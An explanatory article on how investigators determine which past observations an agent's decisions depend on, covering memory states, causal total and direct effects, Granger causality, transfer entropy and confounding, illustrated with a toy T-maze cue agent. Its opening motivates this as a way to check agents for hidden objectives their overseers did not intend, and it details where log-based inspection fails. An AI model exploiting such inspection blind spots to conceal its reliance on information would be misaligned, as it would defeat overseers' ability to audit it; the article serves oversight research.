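# Finding which past observations an agent's decisions rely on

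## What it means for a decision to rely on a past observation

In reinforcement learning and in current work on language models, an agent is a system that alternates between receiving observations and taking actions until its task ends. A thermostat can act on the latest reading alone, but most agents of interest can't, because the latest observation leaves out something that matters, such as what lies behind the robot or the address a customer gave last week. Researchers call this condition partial observability. An agent handles it by carrying information forward from step to step, so its action now may depend on something it observed long ago. Anyone who wants to debug the agent, or to check it for a hidden objective (a goal that shapes its behaviour but that its overseers didn't intend and don't see stated), has to find out which old observations its decisions depend on.

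The standard small example is the T-maze, which goes back to work by Bakker in 2001. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which the agent starts with equal probability in one of two corridors. At the far end, the reward is up in one corridor and down in the other. A signal on the first square shows which corridor the agent is in, and no later square repeats it, so the agent has to remember the signal until it reaches the junction.

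### Memory update, then policy

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a state that changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. What it has to go on at step t is a history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where o stands for observations and a for actions, and the history gets longer with every step. The classical approach compresses it into a belief state: the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything so far. Computing that takes a correct model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, work instead with any local state that the agent can update as it goes. In slightly altered notation, with mₜ for the memory state:

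mₜ = φ(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π(mₜ)

The update φ combines the agent's previous memory state with its last action and newest observation to produce mₜ. The policy π then picks an action based on mₜ, possibly at random. Unrolling the first line back to step 1 shows that mₜ is a function of the whole history. An old observation can therefore affect a later decision by staying in the memory state, and by influencing an earlier action that changed what the agent saw afterward.

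These equations don't determine what φ keeps. A belief state keeps everything relevant to the task, while a trained network keeps whatever it learned to keep. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a policy's context length from its memory length. Context length is the number of recent steps the policy takes as input. Memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its action probabilities, so older steps have no effect on them. An agent's design documents would give only its context length, which could be 1,000 even if its memory length were 1.

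### Three kinds of memory state

A recurrent hidden state is a fixed-size vector that a neural network rewrites at every step. An investigator with access to the network can record every number in it, but the numbers are unlabeled and all the past observations share the same vector. In *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) study a simpler memory, the running average mₜ = λmₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)oₜ, with λ between 0 and 1. They prove that, under mild conditions (λ is rational, the possible observations are linearly independent, and the histories are finite), two different histories never produce the same average. In principle, then, the average preserves the complete history. But when each observation is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, two histories that agree on their last k observations produce averages at most √2·λᵏ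 apart. For λ = ½ and k = 9, that is less than 0.003, so a policy would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to act on the earlier difference. Trained recurrent networks are not running averages and can learn to keep a fact from fading, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

A context window is the text or recent frames that a model such as a transformer receives in full at each step. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey (Du, 2026), describes this kind of memory as fully transparent. Anyone can read the words in the window, but reading them doesn't reveal how the network uses them. Windows also fill up, and many agents then condense the older text into summaries. Each pass tends to drop rare details, which Du calls summarization drift. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first compression but is gone by the third. An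 investigator who then searches the window won't find the instruction, though traces of its influence may remain in the agent's other notes.

External stores are files, databases or searchable indexes outside the model. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the whole repository from the part that the agent retrieves at a given step. This distinction matters for inspection because the repository shows only what the agent could have looked up, and a log of retrievals is needed to show what reached the model. Stores also merge, overwrite and delete entries, so an entry may not be traceable to a single observation.

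Some memory is in the environment, outside the agent and its tools. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation which guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once had that page unfolded. They trained simple agents to navigate a grid, with and without a visible path on the floor. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Inspecting only the agent's own memory would miss its reliance on the path.

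### Stored, read and used

"The agent remembers the address" can mean three things that people confuse: the memory state still contains the observation, the computation behind this particular decision takes it in, or the decision would have been different without it. The first two are nearly equivalent in a context window, because the model receives everything in the window. They differ with an external store, because each retrieval gives the model only some of what is stored. The third can differ from both.

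*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures how often language-model agents that use tools act on a past fact they have retrieved. In its benchmark, an early episode establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, and a later episode can succeed only with that fact. An automated check confirms that the later episode's inputs don't contain it, and agents without memory succeeded on none of these tasks. In the hardest setting, an intermediate episode revises the fact. One agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with a memory that retrieves past text by similarity. The retrieved text contained the correct latest value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the automatic tracer sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. Similarity search also tends to return the outdated value next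 to the new one, so in some of the other 25 episodes the agent may have relied on the wrong observation rather than on none.

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences, each in two ways. They asked about the preference directly, for instance whether the user has seasonal allergies, and they set a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history in its context, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, acted on 16.3%. A second language model scored the picnic plans by comparing each with a plan from the same model without any memory. This comparison is similar to the third question but narrower, because a plan fails if it doesn't reflect the preference better than the memoryless plan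 does, even though the stored preference could still have changed it in some other way.

The terms for these failures aren't settled. *MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates forgetting, where the information is gone, from retrieval failure, where it exists but the system can't locate it. It calls any failure after that point the Memory-Action Gap. This gap begins once the memory-management software can process the information, even if the information never reaches the model's prompt. It therefore includes some cases where information is stored but not read, as well as those where it is read but not used.

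Inside a network, the information that a probe (a simple model trained to read information out of internal activations) can recover can also differ from what affects the network's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where a language model gave the wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which replacing parts of an image-counting network changed its answer although probes found little count information in those parts.

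### Reliance, total effect and direct effect

Only the question about a different decision concerns reliance. A decision relies on a past observation if changing that observation would change the decision or its probability. Changing it means intervening: someone sets the input to a chosen value, regardless of what the environment would have supplied, and lets the agent run. The notation do(o₁ = x) marks an input that someone has set in this way, as opposed to one that merely turned out to be x. What Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the total effect is the behaviour of the outcome under such settings, with everything downstream free to respond. For a choice between left and right at step 10 it comes down to one difference:

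total effect = P(a₁₀ = left | do(o₁ = left)) − P(a₁₀ = left | do(o₁ = right))

The definition leaves two choices open. The first is what to put in place of the observation, such as the opposite value, a blank, or a typical observation from other episodes. The second is whether to make the comparison in one episode, with all other inputs unchanged, or to average over many episodes. Either choice can change whether the decision counts as relying on the observation, as the examples below show.

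The direct effect is the change that remains when the investigator holds everything between the observation and the decision fixed. In nonlinear systems, it depends on the values at which these intermediates are held. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. If the investigator holds aspirin at the amount this patient takes when untreated, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so what Pearl calls the natural direct effect is zero. The treatment does work when aspirin is held at an ordinary dose, and its effect is then a controlled direct effect.

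Defining an old observation's direct effect on an agent's decision requires choosing which variables between the two to hold fixed. The useful choice is to fix what is visible from outside, which includes later observations, actions, and any notes the agent writes, and to let the hidden state vary with the old observation. If the hidden state were also fixed, no old observation could have a direct effect, because that state is the policy's only input.

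Working out a total effect link by link can give the wrong answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived with no boulder, so the boulder has no total effect on survival even though each link holds. Similarly, an agent might take a detour because it saw a warning, but arrive where it would have arrived anyway. Reasoning link by link can be trusted when every route from cause to effect passes through one intermediate and the cause can set that intermediate to each of its values.

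### The cue agent

A useful example is an agent for which we already know which observations each decision relies on. The cue agent acts in a simplified version of the passive T-maze that Ni and colleagues built. At step 1 it sees a cue C, which is left or right with equal probability. It moves forward at every step until the last. At step 4 a lamp lights up on the left or the right, matching C with probability 0.9, but the agent ignores it. At step 10, the last step, the agent turns to the side that C indicated, which it has stored in its hidden state.

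The agent turns left with probability 1 when the cue is set to left and probability 0 when it is set to right, so the cue's total effect is 1. Its direct effect is also 1, because holding the lamp and the forward moves fixed doesn't change these probabilities. Setting the lamp by hand leaves the probability of a left turn at one half whichever side is chosen, so the lamp's effect is 0. Yet when nobody intervenes, the agent turns to the lamp's side in 90% of episodes.

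Three variants change one thing each.

**The note.** At step 2 the agent writes the cue into a note, and at step 10 it acts on the note alone. Changing the cue at step 1 changes the note, which changes the turn, so the total effect is still 1. If the note is held at "left", changing the cue doesn't change the turn, so the direct effect is 0. Language-model agents that act on their own summaries have this structure, and so do agents that leave marks in the world.

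**Exclusive-or.** A second fair cue, independent of C, appears at step 2. The agent turns right if exactly one of the two cues points right, and left otherwise. Flipping either cue always flips the turn, but the direction of the change depends on the other cue. If the second cue is left, switching C from right to left raises the probability of a left turn from 0 to 1. If the second cue is right, the same switch lowers it from 1 to 0. The total effect of C, averaged over episodes, is therefore 0, even though every decision relies on C.

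When the environment shows the same cue at steps 1 and 2 and the agent stores both copies, either copy is enough for it to choose its turn. Blanking one copy leaves the turn unchanged, while blanking both reduces the agent's choice to chance. By the definition above, the decision relies on neither copy alone, yet it clearly relies on the pair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller uses, two children throw rocks at a bottle at once, and either rock would have broken it. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the strict form inside a large language model. In agent memory, it can arise when a system simply keeps both a transcript and a summary of it. Blanking is the cleaner test here because replacing one copy with the opposite cue would make the two conflict, and the outcome would then depend on how the agent breaks ties.

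### Kinds of evidence and the access they need

- **Logs only.** Records of observations and actions, with no access to the agent. Granger causality and transfer entropy, which measure how much one series helps to predict another, need nothing more. Nor did Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, who estimated from recorded play of 49 Atari games how much information about an agent's action the earlier frames add to the current one.
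- **Gradients.** The agent's weights, and an unbroken differentiable path from the decision back to the old observation.
- **Replay.** The ability to run the agent again on an altered history. For a direct effect the agent and the recorded inputs are enough. A total effect also takes a simulator, because the environment has to respond to whatever the agent now does differently.
- **Internal edits.** Read access to the memory state for probes, and write access for overwriting it or swapping in a state from another episode.
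- **Testimony.** A way to question the agent, or a transcript to put before an outside judge.

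## Granger causality and transfer entropy on an agent's logs

An investigator who has an agent's logs, but can't run or open the agent, can still test whether its past observations help to predict its actions. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) traces this way of looking for causes to a 1956 paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener illustrated it with weather, which usually moves from west to east, so temperatures in Albany should improve a forecast for Boston more than Boston's temperatures improve one for Albany. The economist Clive Granger turned the idea into a statistical test in the 1960s.

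### Two regressions and a difference of entropies

Granger's test fits two regressions to the series that the investigator wants to predict, which for an agent is its actions. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the regressions are:

restricted: aₜ = c + Σⱼ αⱼ aₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

full: aₜ = c′ + Σⱼ α′ⱼ aₜ₋ⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼ oₜ₋ⱼ + ε′ₜ

The sums run over a chosen number of past steps, called lags, and ε is the residual, the part of the action that the regression fails to predict. The observations Granger-cause the actions if the full regression leaves less residual variance than the restricted one. The standard measure is the log ratio of the two variances:

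F = ln [var(εₜ) / var(ε′ₜ)]

An extra predictor can't make a least-squares fit worse, so F is never negative. If adding the observation history halves the residual variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces residual variance with uncertainty. The entropy H of a variable is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. Transfer entropy is the drop in the action's entropy when the observation history joins the action history:

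T = H(aₜ | past actions) − H(aₜ | past actions, past observations)

The same quantity is the conditional mutual information I(aₜ ; past observations | past actions), which is the information the action shares with past observations, given past actions. It can measure dependence of any form, whereas the regressions above can detect only linear dependence.

The two measures are equivalent up to a factor of two when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian variable's entropy depends only on its variance, so the difference of entropies reduces to half the log ratio of the residual variances. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) used this in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* to prove that F = 2T, with T in nats. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) gives T in bits, as half the base-2 logarithm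 of the same ratio. Each halving of the residual variance therefore adds 0.5 bits of transfer entropy.

Most agents choose from a short list of actions, and the equivalence between Granger causality and transfer entropy fails in that setting. Suppose the cue agent's logs record left as +1 and right as −1, and an investigator predicts the turn at step 10 across many episodes. The cue predicts the turn perfectly, so the full regression has no residual variance and F is infinite. The transfer entropy is only 1 bit, because the turn had only one bit of uncertainty. In the exclusive-or variant, the turn is the product of the two cues. A linear regression on both cues predicts nothing, because neither cue correlates with the product, so F is 0. The transfer entropy from the pair of cues is still 1 bit. Logistic regression also misses this dependence unless the investigator adds the product as a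 predictor.

An agent sees oₜ before it chooses aₜ, but the usual transfer entropy counts observations only up to step t − 1. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, includes the current observation by summing I(o₁, …, oₜ ; aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) over all steps. Amblard and Michel show that it equals the sum of the transfer entropies plus a term for instantaneous coupling. An analysis of memory should instead condition on oₜ, so that information the agent could have read from oₜ isn't attributed to older observations.

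### From a log to an estimate

The analyst must first choose which lags to test, and this choice can determine the result. For the cue agent, an estimate that uses only the previous observation is 0 at every step, because the cue is nine steps old when the agent acts on it. Including all nine earlier steps solves this, but nine binary observations already have 512 possible histories. Testing one old step at a time avoids this growth. *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling* does this for a simulated agent at lags from 1 to 625,000 steps. At short and medium lags, information flowed from the structure of the agent's connections to its neural activity, and at long lags it flowed the other way. Testing only the shorter lags or only the longer ones would have suggested a one-way influence.

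The investigator then has to decide which samples to combine. Pooling over time treats every step as another sample of the same relationship, so a few long episodes provide many samples. Pooling over episodes compares the same step across many runs, which requires more runs but can show when a dependence appears. For example, the cue gives 1 bit about the cue agent's action at step 10 and none at the other nine steps. The average over the episode is 0.1 bits per decision, which could also come from an agent that depends weakly on the cue at every step. Pooling over time also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't change, which isn't true while it is still learning.

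The obvious estimator counts how often each combination occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. It fails when the histories are long. With 20 binary observations per episode, there are over a million possible histories, so in a log of 1,000 episodes almost every history occurs once, followed by one action. The action then looks completely determined by the history, even if the agent chose at random. Corrected estimators reduce this upward bias, but they can't make up for the lack of repeated histories.

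For continuous data, investigators usually assume Gaussian variables or use nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate probabilities from the distances between samples. Das and ten Wolde (2025), in *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling*, checked these methods against exact values, which they could compute because they knew the equations of their simulated systems. The Gaussian method was accurate for a linear system but failed for a nonlinear one. The nearest-neighbour method and the use of only one past step both produced large systematic errors. An investigator with an unfamiliar agent's logs has no exact value to check an estimate against.

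Neural networks offer another way to go beyond linear regression. Earlier methods trained one network per series and penalized its input weights so that the series it didn't need dropped out. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, train a single network to predict all the series together, then compare its errors with and without one series' past. They tested the method on small simulations with three series, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 1.00 when one series drove the other two and when two series drove the third. It averaged 0.88, with a wide spread, when the first series drove the second and the second drove the third. This kind of chain arises when an agent writes a cue into a note and later acts on the note. The network models the log, so its errors are evidence about the agent only if it has learned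 to predict the agent well.

An estimate above zero still needs a significance test, because chance alone produces positive values. When the observations contribute nothing, the estimate of F follows a known (chi-squared) distribution in large samples, which provides a basis for the test. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy in 2009. In practice, a permutation test can be used instead. It repeatedly shuffles the data to break the link being tested, recomputes the estimate each time, and checks whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

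The result of a significance test for memory use depends on what is randomized. In *Memory Lens*, Dann and colleagues replaced each action with one drawn at random from the agent's overall action frequencies. They did this 100 times and called memory use significant if the real estimate reached the 95th percentile. But this also breaks the link between the action and the current frame, so it compares the agent with one that ignores all observations. Random actions leave more uncertainty, and when each history has few samples, histories can appear to explain more of it by chance. This probably sets the threshold too high and hides weak memory use. A better test of memory would shuffle only the old observation, among samples with the same current observation and intervening history. Testing many lags can also produce false positives. With three earlier frames in each of 49 games, a correctly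 calibrated 5% test would flag about seven of the 147 cases even if no agent used memory.

The measures so far are averages over many decisions. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) shows how to split the usual measure for Gaussian data into local values, one for each time point, whose average is that measure. For transfer entropy, the local value is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability given the observation history to its probability without that history. For example, if a noisier cue agent turns to the cue's side in only 90% of episodes, the local value is 0.85 bits in those episodes and −2.32 bits in the rest, where the cue made the actual turn look less likely. The average is 0.53 bits. The local value still doesn't measure reliance in a single episode, because its probabilities come from all the others.

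### What unlimited data would leave open

With an endless log and exact estimates, each cue in the exclusive-or variant gives 0 bits about the turn on its own and 1 bit once the other cue is known. An investigator who tests observations one at a time would conclude that the agent ignores both cues, although every turn relies on both. An investigator who tests each cue while conditioning on the other gets 1 bit for each, which adds up to 2 bits even though the action has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

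James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) use this case to criticize transfer entropy in *Information Flows?*, along with a second one in which a series combines its own last value with another series by exclusive-or. An agent would behave like that if it reversed direction every time a light flashed, with a flash on half of all steps. Neither the history of flashes nor the previous direction predicts the agent's next direction alone, but together they determine it. The transfer entropy from flashes to direction is 1 bit, which seems to make the flashes the whole explanation, even though adding the previous direction to the history of flashes also supplies the full bit.

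"Information Flows? A Critique of Transfer Entropies" traces the mistake of treating transfer entropy as a flow to the assumption that conditioning only subtracts information. Conditioning on a third variable removes the information it shares with the source, but also adds information that appears only when the two are combined. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of what the source provides uniquely and what it provides only jointly with the target's own past, and it can't separate the two amounts. The paper accepts transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and objects only to calling it a flow.

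The note variant, in which the agent acts on its own written copy of the cue, has the reverse problem. Transfer entropy conditions on the agent's own past, which includes the note because the agent wrote it. Once the note is known, the cue adds no information, so its contribution falls from 1 bit to 0, even though changing the cue would change the turn. If the investigator includes only movements in the action series and leaves out the notes, the contribution is 1 bit again. Language-model agents write plans and summaries between almost every pair of actions, so for them this choice can determine the result.

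Persistence in an agent's actions has the same effect, even without notes. If an agent sees a cue, turns left and keeps walking left, the cue contributes 1 bit at the first leftward step. After that, the agent's previous action predicts the next one, so the cue contributes nothing, even if the agent consults its memory of the cue at every step.

| Version of the cue agent | Bits from the cue alone | Bits after conditioning | Does the turn rely on the cue? |
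|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 (on past actions) | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 (on the second cue) | Yes |
| Note | 1 | 0 (on the note) | Yes |
| Same cue shown twice | 1 | 0 (on the second copy) | Not on either copy alone |

The last two rows have the same numbers but different answers. In both versions, the first cue, the later copy or note, and the turn always agree, so no statistic computed from those three variables can show whether the copy or note passed the information on or merely repeated it.

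Finer measures help with part of this. In *Modes of Information Flow*, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018) split the information that one series gives about another into intrinsic, shared and synergistic parts. They measure the intrinsic part with a quantity from cryptography that bounds how much of a secret two parties can agree on while a third listens in. It is the smallest conditional mutual information over all ways of blurring the conditioning variable. With this method, the information from the basic agent's cue is entirely intrinsic, and that from the exclusive-or cue is entirely synergistic. The information is entirely shared for both the note and the repeated cue, so the method can't distinguish those two cases.

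Milder versions of the exclusive-or problem are common. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, worked through all 16 ways in which two independent binary inputs can determine a binary output. For exclusive-or and its negation, the separate transfer entropies are both zero, although the output has one bit of entropy. For eight others, including "and", the two transfer entropies add up to 0.62 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than the output's entropy of 0.81. Transfer entropy is correct for the remaining six, which depend on one input or none.

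They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and mutates the best performers, to evolve small digital brains made of such gates. Some of these brains detected motion and others located sounds. They knew the wiring, so they could compare it with the influences that transfer entropy inferred from recordings of the brains. Transfer entropy missed some real influences and reported some that didn't exist, and its error rate depended strongly on the task.

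### When actions change later observations

An agent's observations affect its actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. With this kind of feedback, transfer entropy can be larger in the direction opposite to the main influence. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, cite their earlier demonstration that in certain communication networks with feedback, the larger Granger influence runs from the receiver to the sender, opposite to the message, even with ideal measurements. This can happen when the receiver reports what it has understood so far and the sender transmits only corrections, because the sender's next signal then depends heavily on the receiver's last one.

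More data wouldn't fix this, because the measure doesn't account for what the influence is about. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore define information flow relative to a chosen message. They model the system as a network of nodes that transmit to one another at successive moments, and treat a node's memory as a transmission to itself. They also require that information about the message can't disappear from the whole system at one moment and reappear later. Defining flow this way makes the question better posed for an agent with memory, since the investigator can choose the cue as the message and follow it from step to step. However, the log has to include the agent's memory state as well as its observations and actions. Their measure is still observational, with no intervention on the cue.

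Das and ten Wolde found another odd effect of feedback, this time using exact values of transfer entropy. They simulated three variables in which the first affects the second, the second affects the third, and the second also feeds back to the first. The first can influence the third only through the second. Yet once the feedback was about as strong as the forward influence, the transfer entropy from the first to the third exceeded that from the first to the second, because the first had come to reflect the second, which the third was copying. Ranking the links in an agent's memory by transfer entropy could therefore put a link between two variables with no direct connection at the top.

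### Results on agents

*Memory Lens* is the most direct attempt to measure an agent's memory from its behaviour. Dann and colleagues used deep Q-networks, an early kind of deep reinforcement-learning agent, trained separately on 49 Atari games. Each network received the last four frames, so the maximum reach of its memory was known in advance. The experimenters recorded 10,000 games per network and estimated a series of conditional mutual informations:

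Mᵢ = I(aₜ ; zₜ₋ᵢ | oₜ, zₜ₋ᵢ₊₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here z combines the observation, action and reward at one step. M₁ is the information the previous step adds to the current frame, M₂ is what the step before that adds to both, and so on. The analysis pooled all time steps because training had finished and the policies were fixed. The amount of information from earlier frames differed sharply between games, although every network had the same four-frame window.

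Dann and colleagues prove that M₁ + M₂ + … can't exceed the logarithm of the number of distinct memory states that the behaviour requires. For the cue agent at step 10, the sum is 1 bit, so any agent that behaves this way needs at least two memory states. This lower bound is loose for an agent that stores a lot but rarely acts on it. Considering only situations where the investigator expects memory to matter can tighten the bound.

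The guarantee covers the total, but the division among steps is less trustworthy. Each Mᵢ counts only the information from an older step that later steps don't already supply. In the cue agent's log, the lamp at step 4 matches the cue 90% of the time, so the lamp gets 0.53 bits and the cue gets the remaining 0.47, even though the agent ignores the lamp. The total of 1 bit still correctly measures how much the agent remembers.

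In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (July 2026), Chen, Leighton and colleagues measured transfer entropy in both directions between sensation and action for swimming bacteria, crawling worms, walking flies and reinforcement-learning agents. They call the flow from sensation to action reactive and the flow from action to sensation active. To make estimation feasible, they reduced each series to two values, such as "up the gradient" and "down the gradient", and used a single past step.

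In the paper's simplest model of navigation, a formula combining the two flows explained about 95% of the variation in performance, compared with about 40% for the square root of the reactive flow alone. The formula also predicted performance to first order in the animal recordings. Equally good navigators could differ in their balance of the two flows. In a simple choice task, a learning agent's reactive flow rose and its active flow fell as its choices became less random.

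These results describe how tightly an agent is coupled to its surroundings at the present moment. Chen and colleagues leave out the agent's internal states and name memory as a possible extension. An observation that matters only many steps later, like the cue, would contribute nothing to the one-step measure. They also work with rates in continuous time, where the reactive flow can be infinite if an agent's action is a deterministic function of what it senses. That isn't a problem for bacteria, but many trained agents act deterministically once learning ends.

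If the log also includes the agent's memory state, these methods can follow a single remembered item. In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) evolved 100 small recurrent networks to compare two numbers. Each network received the first number, the cue, until time 5 and nothing until time 15. It then received the second number and had to report whether it was one higher or one lower than the cue. By pooling over trials at each moment, they could separate information about the cue that came from the stimulus from information that came from the network. While the cue was present, the stimulus was at first the only source, and then the two sources became redundant. Between the two numbers, the network was the only source.

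In the same study, Candadai and Izquierdo first computed predictive information, the total information that a network's activity gives about future stimuli. They found similar amounts in the evolved networks and in random ones that couldn't do the task, because a network driven by a regular input reflects the input's regularities whether or not it uses them. Only splitting the information by source and by time separated the two groups. Even this finer analysis shows only where information about the cue was available, not that the answer depended on it.

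How an agent learned may also affect how easy its information flow is to read. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* compares evolved recurrent networks with ones trained by gradient descent, on a task that requires remembering observations and combining them over several steps. Transfer entropy was more concentrated in the evolved networks. Much of the encouraging evidence for these methods comes from evolved agents with only a few neurons, so it may not apply to large networks trained by gradient descent.

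Randall Beer and Paul Williams studied a task similar to Candadai and Izquierdo's, but with an agent that could move. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent should catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. The agent could also store information about the first object's size in its position, so analyzing only its neurons might miss part of what it remembers. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses on a system, each giving a different kind of explanation.

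## How shared causes and changing behaviour mislead log statistics

The cue agent ignores the lamp, but the lamp still carries 0.531 bits about the agent's turn because the lamp and the turn agree in 90% of episodes. They agree because the cue determines the turn and, in most episodes, the side of the lamp. The cue is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. Once the analysis includes the cue, the lamp adds 0 bits, because a left cue leads to a left turn whichever lamp comes on.

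### Why an agent's observations share causes

In a partially observable world, one hidden state produces everything the agent sees. An agent that handles a customer's complaint may read an angry email, a refund request and a poor review, all caused by the same late delivery. If it relied only on the email, the other two would still predict what it did. The agent's own actions create more of these correlations, because they partly determine what it observes next. Suppose the cue agent, as it walked, drifted toward the side it had memorized. It would then see more of the wall on that side, and seeing the wall would predict the turn even if the agent ignored it.

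Adding a variable to the analysis can remove a false link or create one. In *VARX Granger Analysis*, Parra, Nentwich and colleagues (2024) describe recordings of people breathing to a rhythm, in which pupil size and heart rate seemed to affect each other until the model included respiration. They also warn that an added variable can create a link if it is a collider, meaning a common effect of two others. In the exclusive-or variant, for example, the two cues are independent, but they always agree in episodes that end in a left turn, so within those episodes each cue carries 1 bit of information about the other. An investigator who keeps only the successful episodes of a log may create links in the same way.

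Agents are easier to analyse than brains and economies in one respect, because a policy acts only on its memory state. If the analysis conditions on the starting memory and on everything the agent has observed and done since, the outside world can't affect the decision in any unrecorded way, so it can't confound the link between an observation and the decision. Any hidden confounder must therefore be something the investigator left out of the analysis.

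An analysis can easily leave something out, though. If it covers only the cue agent's last eight steps, it includes the lamp, which is six steps old at the turn, but not the cue, which is nine steps old. The cue is then a hidden confounder even though the log contains it. Some logs are themselves incomplete because they omit the system prompt, store a caption in place of each image, or begin after the agent has filled its external store.

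### Remedies for a missing cause

Confounders are easiest to handle when they have been measured. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses machine learning to predict every series from the measured confounders, subtracts the predictions, and runs a regression on what remains. The confounders' effects can take any nonlinear form. In a simulation with three series and three confounders, 4.7% of the links the method reported were false, compared with 12.9% for ordinary vector autoregression, the many-variable form of Granger's regressions. PCMCI, an established method based on conditional-independence tests, did about as well, at 4.5%. The new method also tracks changes in the number of relevant lags. However, it assumes that the series affect one another linearly, so it would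 miss the exclusive-or agent's reliance on its cues.

When nobody measured the confounder, researchers can use algorithms derived from Fast Causal Inference. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists three versions for time series: tsFCI, SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI. These algorithms test many pairs of variables for independence, given various sets of other variables, and work out which causal structures could have produced the pattern. Often there are several. With data on only the lamp and the turn, such a method could show at most that the lamp affects the turn, something hidden affects both, or both are true. The methods also assume that a cause and its effect don't look independent by coincidence. The exclusive-or agent violates this assumption, since neither cue alone predicts the turn.

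Another option is to compare environments, because a real dependence should hold in all of them. If the lamp in a second maze matched the cue only half the time, its 0.531 bits of information about the turn would fall to 0 there, while the cue would still carry 1 bit. But this works only if how often the lamp matches the cue differs between environments. If the lamp matches the cue 90% of the time in every maze, its false link to the turn is as stable as the cue's true one. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that more environments don't help when the hidden pathway is the same in all of them.

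The paper's own method, GRACE, uses the opposite signal and counts a link as real if it deviates in some environment. It assumes that something has changed the strength of a real link in some environments, and that nobody recorded where. In the paper's retail example, hidden consumer sentiment makes the sales of two products rise and fall together, while a promotion in one region changes how one product's sales affect another's. GRACE splits the dynamics into a part that all environments share, a few local deviations, and a hidden component.

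For a linear system, Zhang and colleagues prove that GRACE can find the altered environments if a link changes by a large enough amount in at least one but fewer than half of them (one to four out of ten, for example). The hidden cause must also contribute equally in every environment, and the observed variables must not affect it. Agents often violate this last condition because their actions routinely change the hidden state of the world. Also, the link from an old observation to a decision is inside the agent, so its strength changes only if something alters the agent, such as a new prompt or further training. An investigator who can alter the agent can probably run better tests than GRACE.

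### Two series that change together

Time can be a confounder. A series is nonstationary if its statistical behaviour changes over time, as an agent's does while it learns or when it switches from exploring a building to carrying something out of it.

Two binary series are generated independently, and each is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first half of a log and 0.1 in the second. Within either half, one series carries no information about the other. Over the whole log, each is 1 half the time, so the series would agree on 50% of steps if the pooled values were independent. They instead agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, because a step where one series is 1 probably comes from the first half, where the other is usually 1 too. The pooled mutual information is 1 − H(0.18) ≈ 0.32 bits, where H(0.18) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 18% of the time.

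Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, which removes some of this but not all. If the target's last value was 1, its next value is 1 with probability 0.82. If the other series' last value was also 1, the probability rises to 0.89, and if it was 0, the probability falls to 0.50. On average, knowing the other series' last value reduces the uncertainty about the target's next value from 0.68 to 0.59 bits, so the one-lag transfer entropy is 0.09 bits even though neither series affects the other.

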